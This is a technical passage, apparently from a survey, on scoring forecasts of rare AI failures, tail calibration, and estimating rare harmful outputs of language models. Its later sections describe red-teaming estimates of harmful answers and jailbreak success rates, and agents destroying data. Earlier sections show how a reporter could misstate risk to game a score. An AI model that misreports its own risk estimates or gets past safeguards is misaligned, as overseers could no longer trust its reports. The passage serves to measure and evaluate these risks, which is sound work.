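| $\alpha$ | Related score | Report ten times too low | Report ten times too high |
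|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the Brier score | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | Boosting loss, for small probabilities (doubled) | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | None of the above | 40.5 | 0.405 |

At $\alpha=1.5$, understating a risk and overstating it by the same factor receive the same penalty. Above that value, understating receives the larger penalty, and the gap widens as the factor grows. The log score corresponds to a value below 1.5. Despite its reputation for punishing overconfidence, when the failure probability is small it penalizes a report that is ten times too high almost five times as much as one that is ten times too low.

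Parulekar and Liu suggest $\alpha=1.5$ for comparing methods neutrally, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product's safety, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. They also allow a rarity premium, an extra factor of $q^{-\gamma}$ that gives rarer events more weight in the average. With $\gamma=1$, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

### How the ranking of estimators reverses

Parulekar and Liu used the new loss to compare four methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The main two are Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), an existing method that tends to overestimate, and their own method, GA-AMLS. Both use the model's internal activations. The table gives their average losses over eight kinds of input.

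| Model | QLD, $\alpha=1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha=1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha=2$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally ($\alpha=1.5$), GA-AMLS scores clearly better than QLD on two models and roughly ties on the third. When underestimates are penalized more ($\alpha=2$), QLD scores better on all three. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth overall, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. Ignoring the shift, the penalty for an estimate 1,000 times too low is 59 at $\alpha=1.5$ and 992 at $\alpha=2$. For an estimate 1,000 times too high, it is 59 at $\alpha=1.5$ and 5.9 at $\alpha=2$. A few severe underestimates can therefore dominate the average loss at $\alpha=2$, while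 QLD's tendency to overestimate adds little to its loss.

Near-ties are less certain than the reversal, because the reference probabilities are estimates too. For an event with probability 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, so the relative standard error is 48 per cent. After removing the events with the fewest occurrences, Parulekar and Liu found that GA-AMLS no longer won on every model at $\alpha=1.5$. Its advantage was mostly on the rarer events. On the two-layer model, for events with at least 2,000 recorded occurrences, QLD had a loss of 15 and GA-AMLS had a loss of 89.

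The treatment of zero estimates also affects the ranking. In Wu and Hilton's original experiment, two methods that search for inputs producing the rare token both beat QLD. In Parulekar and Liu's newer comparison, both do far worse than QLD, and their average losses at $\alpha=2$ are in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates with a fitted formula, which raised the search methods' zeros and could also correct a consistent bias in any method. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, and they also fixed a programming error that had worsened QLD's results. An evaluator should therefore score whichever version people will use, the raw output or a corrected one. If enough reference data exist to correct the estimates, a consistent bias matters less than scatter.

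### Why unequal penalties can still be honest

A score can punish understatement more heavily without rewarding padding, where a reporter adds a safety margin to its true belief, if the asymmetry comes from the weight function. Buja and colleagues show that the slope of the expected score is $(p-q)\,\omega(p)$. The weight makes the slope steeper in some places than in others, but as long as the weight is positive, the expected score keeps improving as the report $p$ approaches the belief $q$ from either side.

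The same is true if the reporter is unsure of the failure probability. Suppose it gives even odds to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Its overall probability of a failure is the average of the two, 0.000505, and this is the best report for every value of $\alpha$. Squared error between logarithms is not proper, though it may look fairer because it penalizes overstatement and understatement by the same factor equally. Under this measure, the reporter's best report is 1 in 10,000, about a fifth of its overall probability. Wu and Hilton, who used the measure as a secondary check, also note that it is not proper.

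Unequal penalties are normal among proper scores. As Bickel notes, Savage showed in 1971 that for yes/no questions, only the quadratic (Brier) score gives the same penalty for reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$ as for reporting $q$ when the true probability is $p$. But this symmetry is in absolute differences, so for rare failures the Brier score penalizes a report that is ten times too high 100 times as much as one that is ten times too low.

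Honest reports no longer score best if the evaluator multiplies the penalty whenever a failure happens. If the Brier score counts every failure ten times, the best report for a true probability of 0.001 is 0.0099. As in Gneiting's theorem on weighted scores, the reporter then does best by overstating the probability of failure.

Asymmetry still affects the choice between imperfect reporters. If a developer picks its estimation method using a score with $\alpha=3$, it will tend to pick one that overestimates the risk. This makes sense when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. But anyone who later uses the estimate to set an insurance premium should know that the selection favoured overestimates.

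### When the evaluator sees only outcomes

For most AI agents nobody has a reference probability, only a record of which tasks failed. The weight function still gives a usable score. Using a formula from Buja and colleagues, the version for $\alpha=2$ is, apart from terms that the report can't affect,

$$\ln(p+\varepsilon)+\frac{y+\varepsilon}{p+\varepsilon},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is lowest at the true probability, so honest reports still score best.

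However, even a perfect reporter's average score now depends on the unknown failure rate. So, as with the joint score, the evaluator can compare reporters only on the same tasks.

The shift also needs a different size. With $\varepsilon$ at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, a single failure after a report of zero would add about 3 trillion to the total score, outweighing every other result. A shift of 1 in 10,000 limits the penalty for one failure to about 10,000. With that shift, the agent whose true failure probability is 1 in 1,000 loses an expected 2.8 points by reporting 1 in 10,000 and 7.6 by reporting zero. Under a log score clipped at 0.001, both reports would get the same expected score as an honest one. The incentive to report honestly is weak among probabilities far below the shift, but not zero, so the score remains strictly proper.

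The weights that balance common and rare events are harder to choose, because they depend on the true probability. If the evaluator uses the reported probability $p$ instead, for example by dividing the squared error by $p^2$ so that only the relative error counts, the reporter can avoid almost the whole penalty by exaggerating. For a true probability of 0.001, the honest report has an expected penalty of 999, while a report of 1, which predicts certain failure, has an expected penalty of 0.999. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing each task's weight in advance from something that the report can't influence, such as the failure rate of earlier agents on the same kind of task.

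## What scores cannot show about extreme events

After a disaster, people tend to judge forecasters on that event alone. The press celebrated economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. A higher court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this kind of judgment favours forecasters who always predict disaster.

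### Grading only the disasters

The agent in the example week has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. If it honestly reports that probability, its Brier score is 0.98 in the weeks when the severe loss happens. An agent that predicts the severe loss every week gets a perfect 0 in those weeks. Over all weeks, the honest agent averages 0.0099 and the other agent 0.99, but an evaluator who looks only at the weeks with a severe loss does not see these averages.

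Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation. Each outcome was drawn from a normal distribution whose mean changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the current mean, another knew only the long-run average, and an "extremist" knew the current mean but always added 2.5 to it. Over all 10,000 cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96. In the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, they were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist had the lowest error.

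The cause is the weighting by outcome described in Gneiting's theorem. When only disasters are scored, the best report is the distribution of losses given a disaster. An evaluator can reasonably ask for that, as with the fixed-threshold score for the average large loss, but the weighting is wrong for an evaluator who asked how likely the disaster was.

The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When the forecasters in the simulation could predict nearly all the variation, the informed one scored best even among the extreme cases. Economic growth is much less predictable. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth from 1985 to 2011. The best model over all quarters let its parameters and volatility change over time, but in quarters with growth below 0.1 per cent, a simpler model with constant volatility beat it on both scores and at both forecast horizons.

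An evaluator can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Of all the weeks for which an agent reported a 10 per cent chance of a severe loss, about 10 per cent should have such a loss. A review that starts from a list of incidents has no such benchmark.

### Scores weighted by threshold

A proper score can still emphasise large losses if the weight doesn't depend on what happened. A reported loss distribution gives a probability $F(z)$ that the loss will be at most $z$, for every threshold $z$. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of all these probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan's threshold-weighted version, from 2011, gives some thresholds more weight than others:

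$$\int w(z)\,\bigl[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr]^2\,dz.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual loss $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. To focus on large losses, the evaluator can set $w(z)$ to 1 at and above some threshold and to 0 below it. Quiet weeks still affect the score, because the loss in those weeks stayed below every threshold with weight 1. The table applies the score to the example week, counting thresholds from 100 upwards.

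| Report | Week without the severe loss | Week with the severe loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest distribution | 0.09 | 882 | 8.91 |
| No loss above 100 is possible | 0 | 900 | 9.00 |
| A loss of 1,000 is certain | 900 | 0 | 891 |

The alarmist now comes last by a wide margin. But the agent that denies the risk is only 0.09 behind the honest one, and it scores better in every week without a severe loss. Lerch and colleagues describe this as a general weakness, because the forecast with the lighter tail scores better whenever no outcome in the sample passes the threshold. In one of their simulations, outcomes came from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the test compared a normal forecast with one that was half normal and half the true distribution. With 100 observations, raising the threshold made the test favour the purely normal forecast more often, although it was the worse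 of the two.

The weight selects large losses, not small probabilities, so the score shares the Brier score's weakness at probabilities near zero. Reporting a 0.1 per cent chance of the severe loss instead of 1 per cent raises the expected score by only 0.8 per cent. Lerch and colleagues also give a version that uses the log score at each threshold, where the same understatement raises the expected score by 25 per cent.

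Another option is the censored likelihood score, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011. With a threshold $r$ and a reported density $f$, it is

$$\begin{cases}-\log f(y) & \text{if } y\ge r,\\ -\log F(r) & \text{if } y<r.\end{cases}$$

This score treats all losses below the threshold alike. Both it and the threshold-weighted CRPS are therefore proper but not strictly proper, since a reporter can change how it spreads probability among the smaller losses without affecting its score. Adding the ordinary score to the weighted one makes the total strictly proper.

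Weighted scores may also be no better than ordinary ones at telling two forecasts apart. If one of the forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the likelihoods that the two forecasts gave to the data, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The difference between their ordinary log scores is exactly this comparison. In earlier simulations, tests based on weighted scores gained power as the threshold moved further into the tail, but Lerch and colleagues point out that the sample size grew at the same time. At the same sample sizes, they note, the ordinary log score did about as well or better.

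### How fast the tail thins out

Many natural and financial losses have tails that follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss above $y$ falls roughly as $y^{-1/\gamma}$. The number $\gamma$ is the extreme value index, and a higher value means a heavier tail. Suppose that one agent, with losses in thousands of dollars, exceeds any $y$ above 1 with probability $y^{-3}$, and another with probability $y^{-2}$. Their indices are 1/3 and 1/2. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the second agent runs next week, the combined probability is

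$$0.99\,y^{-3}+0.01\,y^{-2}.$$

The second term is larger than the first for losses above 99, and the first becomes negligible by comparison as losses grow. The mixture therefore has an index of 1/2, the same as the more dangerous agent, however small the chance that this agent runs.

Brehmer and Strokorb call a quantity a max-functional if its value for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values. The largest possible loss is another example, as is the coefficient of tail dependence, which describes how quickly the chance that two losses are both extreme falls compared with the chance that one is. A company running two agents on the same model might well want to know this coefficient.

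Max-functionals pass the mixture test that expected shortfall fails, since two distributions with the same value have mixtures with that value too. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore needed another argument to show that they are not elicitable. Take a distribution with the lower value $x_0$ and one with the higher value $x_1$, and mix them with weight $\lambda$ on the second. Suppose a strictly consistent score exists, and let $D(\lambda)$ be the expected score of reporting $x_0$ minus that of reporting $x_1$. Expected scores average under mixing, so

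$$D(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,D(0)+\lambda\,D(1).$$

$D(0)$ is negative, because $x_0$ is the right answer for the first distribution and lower scores are better. $D(1)$ is positive, because $x_1$ is the right answer for the second. The line between them must cross zero at some $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, where the two reports tie. But the mixture's true value is $x_1$ for every positive $\lambda$, so $x_1$ should score strictly better there, and this contradiction shows that the assumed score cannot exist.

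The argument requires a class of distributions that includes the mixtures. If everyone knew that losses above 1 followed an exact power law, the average of $\ln Y$ would equal $\gamma$, and squared error on the logarithm of the loss would elicit $\gamma$. Under that score, a reporter who believes the mixture above would do best by answering 0.335, although the mixture's true index is 0.5. As with the exponential assumption for expected shortfall, the score works only if the evaluator already knows the shape of the tail.

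### Why companion reports do not help

Expected shortfall needs only one companion, the quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no finite number of companions is enough for a max-functional with no highest attainable value, such as an unbounded one. This holds when each companion is elicitable by itself and changes continuously under mixing, and the companions can vary independently over some range.

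Suppose a set of companion reports determined the extreme value index. Take two distributions that differ in only one of these reports, and mix them in varying proportions. By the mixture property, the other reports stay fixed, while the one that differs passes through every value in between. Every mixture has the same index, the larger of the two original values. So changing that report within the range does not change the index, and the same holds for each of the other reports. The index must therefore have a single value $C$ over the whole range.

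Suppose we mix a small amount of any other distribution into one from this range. If the amount is small enough, the reports stay within the range, so the index is still $C$. But the index of a mixture is the larger of its components' indices, so the added distribution cannot have an index above $C$. $C$ is therefore the highest possible index, which contradicts the assumption that there is no highest value.

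The conditions require companions to be elicitable alone, which excludes expected shortfall. Brehmer and Strokorb think a more technical argument could relax this requirement, but they don't give one.

Expected shortfall avoids the problem because it responds gradually to mixing. For the first power-law agent it is 4.07, and a 1 per cent chance of the second raises it to 4.13. The extreme value index jumps from 1/3 to 1/2 as soon as that chance is above zero. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people usually estimate such an index only to extrapolate to a high quantile or an expected shortfall, which an evaluator can score.

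### Reports of the whole distribution

One might hope to avoid the difficulty by asking for the entire distribution and grading it with a strictly proper score. The true distribution then has the best expected score, but a distribution with a very different tail can come arbitrarily close. Let $Q$ be the truth, $R$ a distribution with a heavier tail, and $P$ a forecast that mixes a fraction $\lambda$ of $R$ into $Q$. Brehmer and Strokorb show that for every proper score with finite expected values,

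$$S(P,Q)-S(Q,Q)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl[S(Q,R)-S(R,R)\bigr].$$

The bracket does not depend on $\lambda$, so the penalty goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. But for every $\lambda > 0$, the forecast has the heavier tail of $R$.

Suppose the first of the two power-law agents is certain to run, but a forecast gives the second a 1 per cent chance of running. The forecast overstates the probability of a loss above 1,000 by a factor of 11 and of a loss above 10,000 by a factor of 101, and the factor keeps growing with the size of the loss. Yet its expected CRPS is only 0.0000033 worse than the honest forecast's, or about 1 part in 90,000. The CRPS penalises a forecast by the same amount for leaving out a 1 per cent chance that is real. Counting only thresholds above 100 makes the relative difference smaller, about 1 part in 1.5 million.

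Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once doesn't solve this either. If a collection of proper scores is strict enough that every forecast with too heavy a tail does worse than the truth by at least some fixed amount on one of them, then the penalties across the collection have no upper limit when the heavier-tailed distribution is true and the lighter one is the forecast. Such a collection could distinguish a right tail from a wrong one, but it would be little use for ranking two wrong forecasts.

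These theorems concern the limit of ever larger losses. The probability of a loss above 10,000, or above any other stated amount, is still elicitable. But an evaluator cannot infer from good scores on a few such probabilities that the reported tail beyond those amounts is right.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking forecasts of extreme losses directly. A forecaster has tail calibration if its forecasts agree with outcomes both in how often losses pass a high threshold and in how far they pass it. For a threshold $t$ and reported distributions $F_i$, the frequency check compares the number of losses above $t$ with the number that the forecasts implied:

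$$\frac{\text{number of losses above } t}{\sum_i\,[1-F_i(t)]}.$$

A ratio of 2 means that large losses happened twice as often as forecast. The severity check uses only the losses above $t$, and finds where each one falls within the part of its forecast that lies above $t$:

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}.$$

If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean the losses were larger than forecast. The formal definition requires both checks to hold in the limit as $t$ rises to the largest possible loss, but in practice an evaluator must choose a threshold low enough to leave some data above it.

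A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other. One that gets the shape of the tail right but gives every large loss a tenth of its true probability would pass only the severity check. A forecaster could also pass only the frequency check, if its high and low forecasts balance out but are unrelated to when the large losses come.

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration. Suppose a loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a forecaster chooses at random between predicting an even spread from 0 to 2 and an even spread from −1 to 1. The errors cancel, so the forecasts look perfect on the usual calibration test. But on average they give a 30 per cent chance of a loss above 0.9, when the true chance is 10 per cent.

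Allen and colleagues applied their checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected the output of a weather model in two ways, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. Both sets of forecasts looked reliable overall. The logistic set had a CRPS about 1 per cent better, so someone choosing by that score would have picked it, even though its tail was far too light for heavy rain. The generalised extreme value set was close to tail calibration, though it did not pass every statistical test.

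The highest threshold in that study was 15 millimetres, around the 99.5th percentile, and hundreds of cases still exceeded it. The 250 batches of agent tasks in the earlier example together contain two or three severe losses on average, too few to learn much from either check.

Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't require a forecaster to tell riskier cases from safer ones, so one who always gives the long-run distribution of losses passes the checks. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases, which for an agent could be kinds of task. This also catches forecasters whose errors cancel when the evaluator pools all the cases.

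### Training for tail calibration

A developer can add the check to the training objective. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, for three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile.

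Wessel and colleagues' penalty combines frequency and severity into one measure of tail miscalibration, and they add a multiple of it to the average CRPS. The sum is no longer a proper score. However, given enough data, the true distribution has a penalty of zero, so it remains the best answer if the model can express it. For comparison, they trained other versions with the threshold-weighted CRPS as the added term. They used three kinds of model: a simple statistical formula, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a generative network that produces sample outcomes. The table gives the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, and negative figures mean the results got worse.

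| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula | Tail penalty | −4.8 | −187 | +65 |
| Statistical formula | Weighted CRPS | −0.1 | −14 | +45 |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1 | −16 | +2 |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.1 | +10 | +49 |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0 | −42 | +57 |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2 | +1 | +49 |

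The fall of 187 per cent is large partly because the formula's overall calibration was good to begin with, and in absolute terms the gain in the tail was larger. Even so, the weighted score seems the better choice here, because it achieved most of that improvement, or more, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the theorems about the far tail, since the threshold was only moderately high and the training data contained many winds above it. Wessel and colleagues say they lacked the data to study higher thresholds.

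When the neural network was trained on the CRPS alone, the quality of its tail depended largely on chance. Wessel and colleagues trained it 100 times, changing only the random starting values and order of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some had reasonable tails and others were badly wrong. Both added terms made the versions more alike. The tail penalty helped most where the original tail was bad and could do slight harm where it was already good, so its average gain for this model was only 2 per cent.

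They also tried penalising errors in severity but not errors in frequency. The model did better on the severity check but much worse on every other measure. It had an incentive to get the shape of the tail right above the threshold, but none to predict how often cases would exceed it, much as in the forecaster's dilemma.

### The dispute over systemic risk

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock have argued publicly about whether scored probabilities help at all with catastrophes. Tetlock's "superforecasting" programme found and trained people who were unusually good at forecasting world events, and combined their answers. It won a series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that single-number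 forecasts are not enough for managing tail risk. They also called superforecasting a "masquerade" that tried to assess tails through sports-like tournaments.

Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) distinguishes whether an event happens from how much harm it does. It argues that skill at yes/no forecasts need not lead to good results when the size of the harm varies, and under some distributions may even lead to worse ones. In the example week, a severe loss of 100,000 has the same probability as one of 1,000, so a Brier score for that event is the same for both.

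Heavy tails also limit what an evaluator can learn from data. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) explains that a quantity is not predictable if its tail is heavy enough, with an extreme value index of 1 or more. With an index between 1/2 and 1, averages settle so slowly that a million observations can be as inadequate as one. An evaluator who compares average losses or scores on such data may wait a very long time for a meaningful answer.

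In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were never designed to measure tails. The organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and that experts thought had a probability between 10 and 90 per cent. On more than 400 of these over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of a control group, rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified information. *False Dichotomy Alert* concedes that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fall towards zero as events become rarer. It accepts that forecasters should report continuous distributions for catastrophic wars, and suggests logarithmic scoring.

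They also argue that precaution depends on probabilities even when nobody states them. Without some judgment of likelihood, they say, anyone with a worst-case story could veto any technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasts let a policymaker catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. In their rough illustration, catching 84 per cent of real threats means accepting false alarms in 50 per cent of harmless cases with superforecasters, and in 67 per cent with ordinary forecasters. How many false alarms to accept is a value judgment, which they leave to the policymaker.

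In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) asked for proof that better event probabilities bring real benefits, and questioned whether refining an estimate from 15 to 17 per cent would make a difference in any practical military situation. They also asked why the programme does not forecast sports and elections, where data are plentiful and accuracy is worth money.

The decision cutoffs from the previous section help to separate these claims. Refining a forecast from 15 to 17 per cent changes the decision only for someone whose cutoff lies between the two, and the gain is at most 2 per cent of the combined loss from a false alarm and a missed disaster. Tetlock and colleagues consider a larger correction, from 1 to 10 per cent, which spans many more cutoffs. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the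 estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 by that much.

But such a cutoff exists only if the expected harm of the disaster is finite. If it is infinite, as it is for a power law with an index of 1 or more, the expected loss is infinite whether the probability of the disaster is 1 per cent or 10 per cent, so a better estimate of that probability changes nothing. Real harms have some upper limit, if only the size of the population or the economy, so the probability does matter. The cutoff may then depend mostly on that limit, but no strictly consistent score can elicit the largest possible loss.

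Neither side had evidence on whether forecasters who do well on events with probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent also do well on much rarer events. Tetlock and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested this, and invited specialists in extreme values to join the studies they were planning.

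## Measuring failures too rare to wait for

Suppose an agent reports that it destroys a customer's data in 1 task out of 10,000. To score that report, an evaluator needs either a long record of outcomes or an independent estimate of the probability. Repeated test runs give an estimate with a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nq}$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $q$ is the true probability. Reducing that error to 10 per cent takes about 1 million runs for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 100 billion for a rate of 1 in a billion.

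The estimate and the report must also be about the same probability. A failure may be rare because few prompts cause it, which is what Wu and Hilton's benchmark measured. It may also be rare because few answers to the same prompt contain it, since language models usually pick each token at random from a predicted distribution. Most of the newer work estimates the second kind, the chance of a bad answer to a fixed prompt.

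### Sampling from a variant that fails more often

Importance sampling runs a variant of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure to undo the exaggeration. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model produces output $y$, let $Q(y)$ be the same for the variant, and let $f(y)$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_y P(y)\,f(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,f(y).$$

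The left side is the failure probability we want. The right side is an average over the variant's outputs, with weight $P(y)/Q(y)$ on each failure. The identity holds as long as the variant can produce every failure the original can.

Suppose an agent loses data in 1 task out of 1,000, either by mistyping a path or by misreading an instruction. The table shows two possible variants, both of which fail half the time.

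| Outcome | Original | Even variant | Weight | Uneven variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped path | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.0004 |
| Misread instruction | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| No data loss | 0.999 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |

In 100 runs, the even variant fails about 50 times, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. The standard error is 10 per cent of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 runs to be as precise.

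The uneven variant is much worse. There is a 90 per cent chance that its 100 runs include no misread instruction, in which case the estimate is about 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. If one misread instruction appears, the estimate rises to about 0.008. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but the variance per run is only about a third lower than with direct sampling. When the estimate is too low, nothing looks wrong, because failures are plentiful and all have the same weight.

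Uneven weights are hard to avoid with long outputs, because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 per cent higher than the variant does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### Ten thousand answers to each query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much a test misses when it samples only one answer per query. They put each of 313 harmful queries to five open models many times and had an automated judge grade the answers. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful answer.

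| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The model produced the single answer by always choosing the most likely next token and the 10,000 answers by random sampling, so the columns differ in more than the number of attempts. The second column is also very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of queries whose answers were all harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's average false alarm rate on that model's answers was below about 2 in 100,000, but the rate could be higher for models that refuse in less standard ways.

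Angell and colleagues then estimated the same probabilities by importance sampling. They report matching the brute-force figures with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Brute-force estimates are a weak check on probabilities near 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 samples, a harmful answer with that probability appears once on average, but 37 per cent of the time it doesn't appear at all. Angell and colleagues left out queries with a brute-force estimate of zero, so the smallest reference value in their comparison is 1 in 10,000, even for a query whose true probability is ten times lower. Some of their importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

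*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested importance sampling on events as rare as 1 in a billion, with better reference values. The work was motivated by failures such as an agent deleting a production database on one run in a very large number, but the tests used short texts from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and mostly harmless events such as the appearance of one unusual token. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation needed to prepare the variant. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value.

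The reference values are good because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. At each step of an ordinary run, Yang and colleagues record the probability of the target token, and they sum these probabilities until the token first appears. The average of this sum over many runs equals the probability of the event, and every run contributes to it, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, the relative standard error was about 1 per cent. The model doesn't compute a probability for "a run that destroys data", which can happen through many different sequences of commands, so there is still no evidence that importance sampling works on real agent failures.

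Yang and colleagues also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which borrows from statistical physics and searches for rare outputs by repeatedly altering parts of existing ones. It found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Reaching the failure in stages

Multilevel splitting keeps the original agent and breaks the failure into a series of less rare steps. Suppose the agent can destroy data only by first gaining write access ($A_1$) and then drafting a bulk deletion ($A_2$). Then

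$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2\mid A_1)\,\Pr(\text{failure}\mid A_2).$$

If each factor is 0.1, the failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 gain write access. The evaluator saves the state of those runs when they gain access, starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, and repeats the process at the next stage. If the restarted runs were independent, these 3,000 partial runs would give a relative standard error of about 16 per cent. Direct sampling would need 37,000 full runs to match that. The advantage grows as the failure becomes rarer. With six such stages, the failure has a probability of 1 in a million, and 6,000 partial runs would give the same precision as about 18 million full ones. In practice, many restarted runs share a history, which reduces the gain.

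The method needs a simulator that can resume from a saved state with fresh randomness, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes for networks. For an agent, that state includes files, databases and the condition of every outside service. Real payments and emails can't be rolled back, so the evaluator has to simulate the services that handle them. The stages must also cover every route to the failure. If one stage requires the agent to gain its own write access, the calculation would miss an agent that deletes data through a borrowed account.

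An unfinished text is easy to save and copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a model at intervals and group its partial answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. They make extra copies in the sparsely filled groups and thin out the crowded ones. Each partial answer has a weight, which is split equally among its copies, so if an answer with weight 0.01 becomes four copies, each has weight 0.0025. The estimated probability of harm is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end. This estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, though a poor choice makes it noisy.

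One test measured how often a small story-writing model continues a given opening with toxic text. The reference value was 1.24 in 100,000. Averaged over 40 repetitions, estimates from two versions of the new method came within 1 and 4 per cent of it, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were 35 per cent above it. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the reference rests on only 13 toxic stories among about a million and has a standard error of 28 per cent. Single estimates from 14,336 samples varied by more than their average value, and the gain over direct sampling was a factor of about two. By the same calculation, Angell and colleagues' method was noisier than direct sampling on this event.

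The same problem affects Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*. They estimate how often jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, would succeed across a population of users in which a chosen fraction is hostile. Splitting works best on a smooth measure of closeness to failure, so they estimate the probability of a stand-in event $A$ and then correct it to the true failure $T$:

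$$\Pr(T)=\Pr(A)\times\frac{\Pr(T\mid A)}{\Pr(A\mid T)}.$$

If the stand-in occurs in 1 out of 1,000 conversations, half of those conversations contain real failures, and the stand-in catches 80 per cent of all failures, the corrected probability of failure is 0.000625. The average error against the reference values was 2.6 per cent, but those values were uncertain by about 28 per cent. The correction also depends on labelled examples of real failures from the population being measured, which are scarce for the failures that most need estimating.

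GA-AMLS, the method that Parulekar and Liu compared with QLD, is also a form of splitting. It works on artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its far-too-low estimates to a poor fit in the tail, an error that more sampling does not remove.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts

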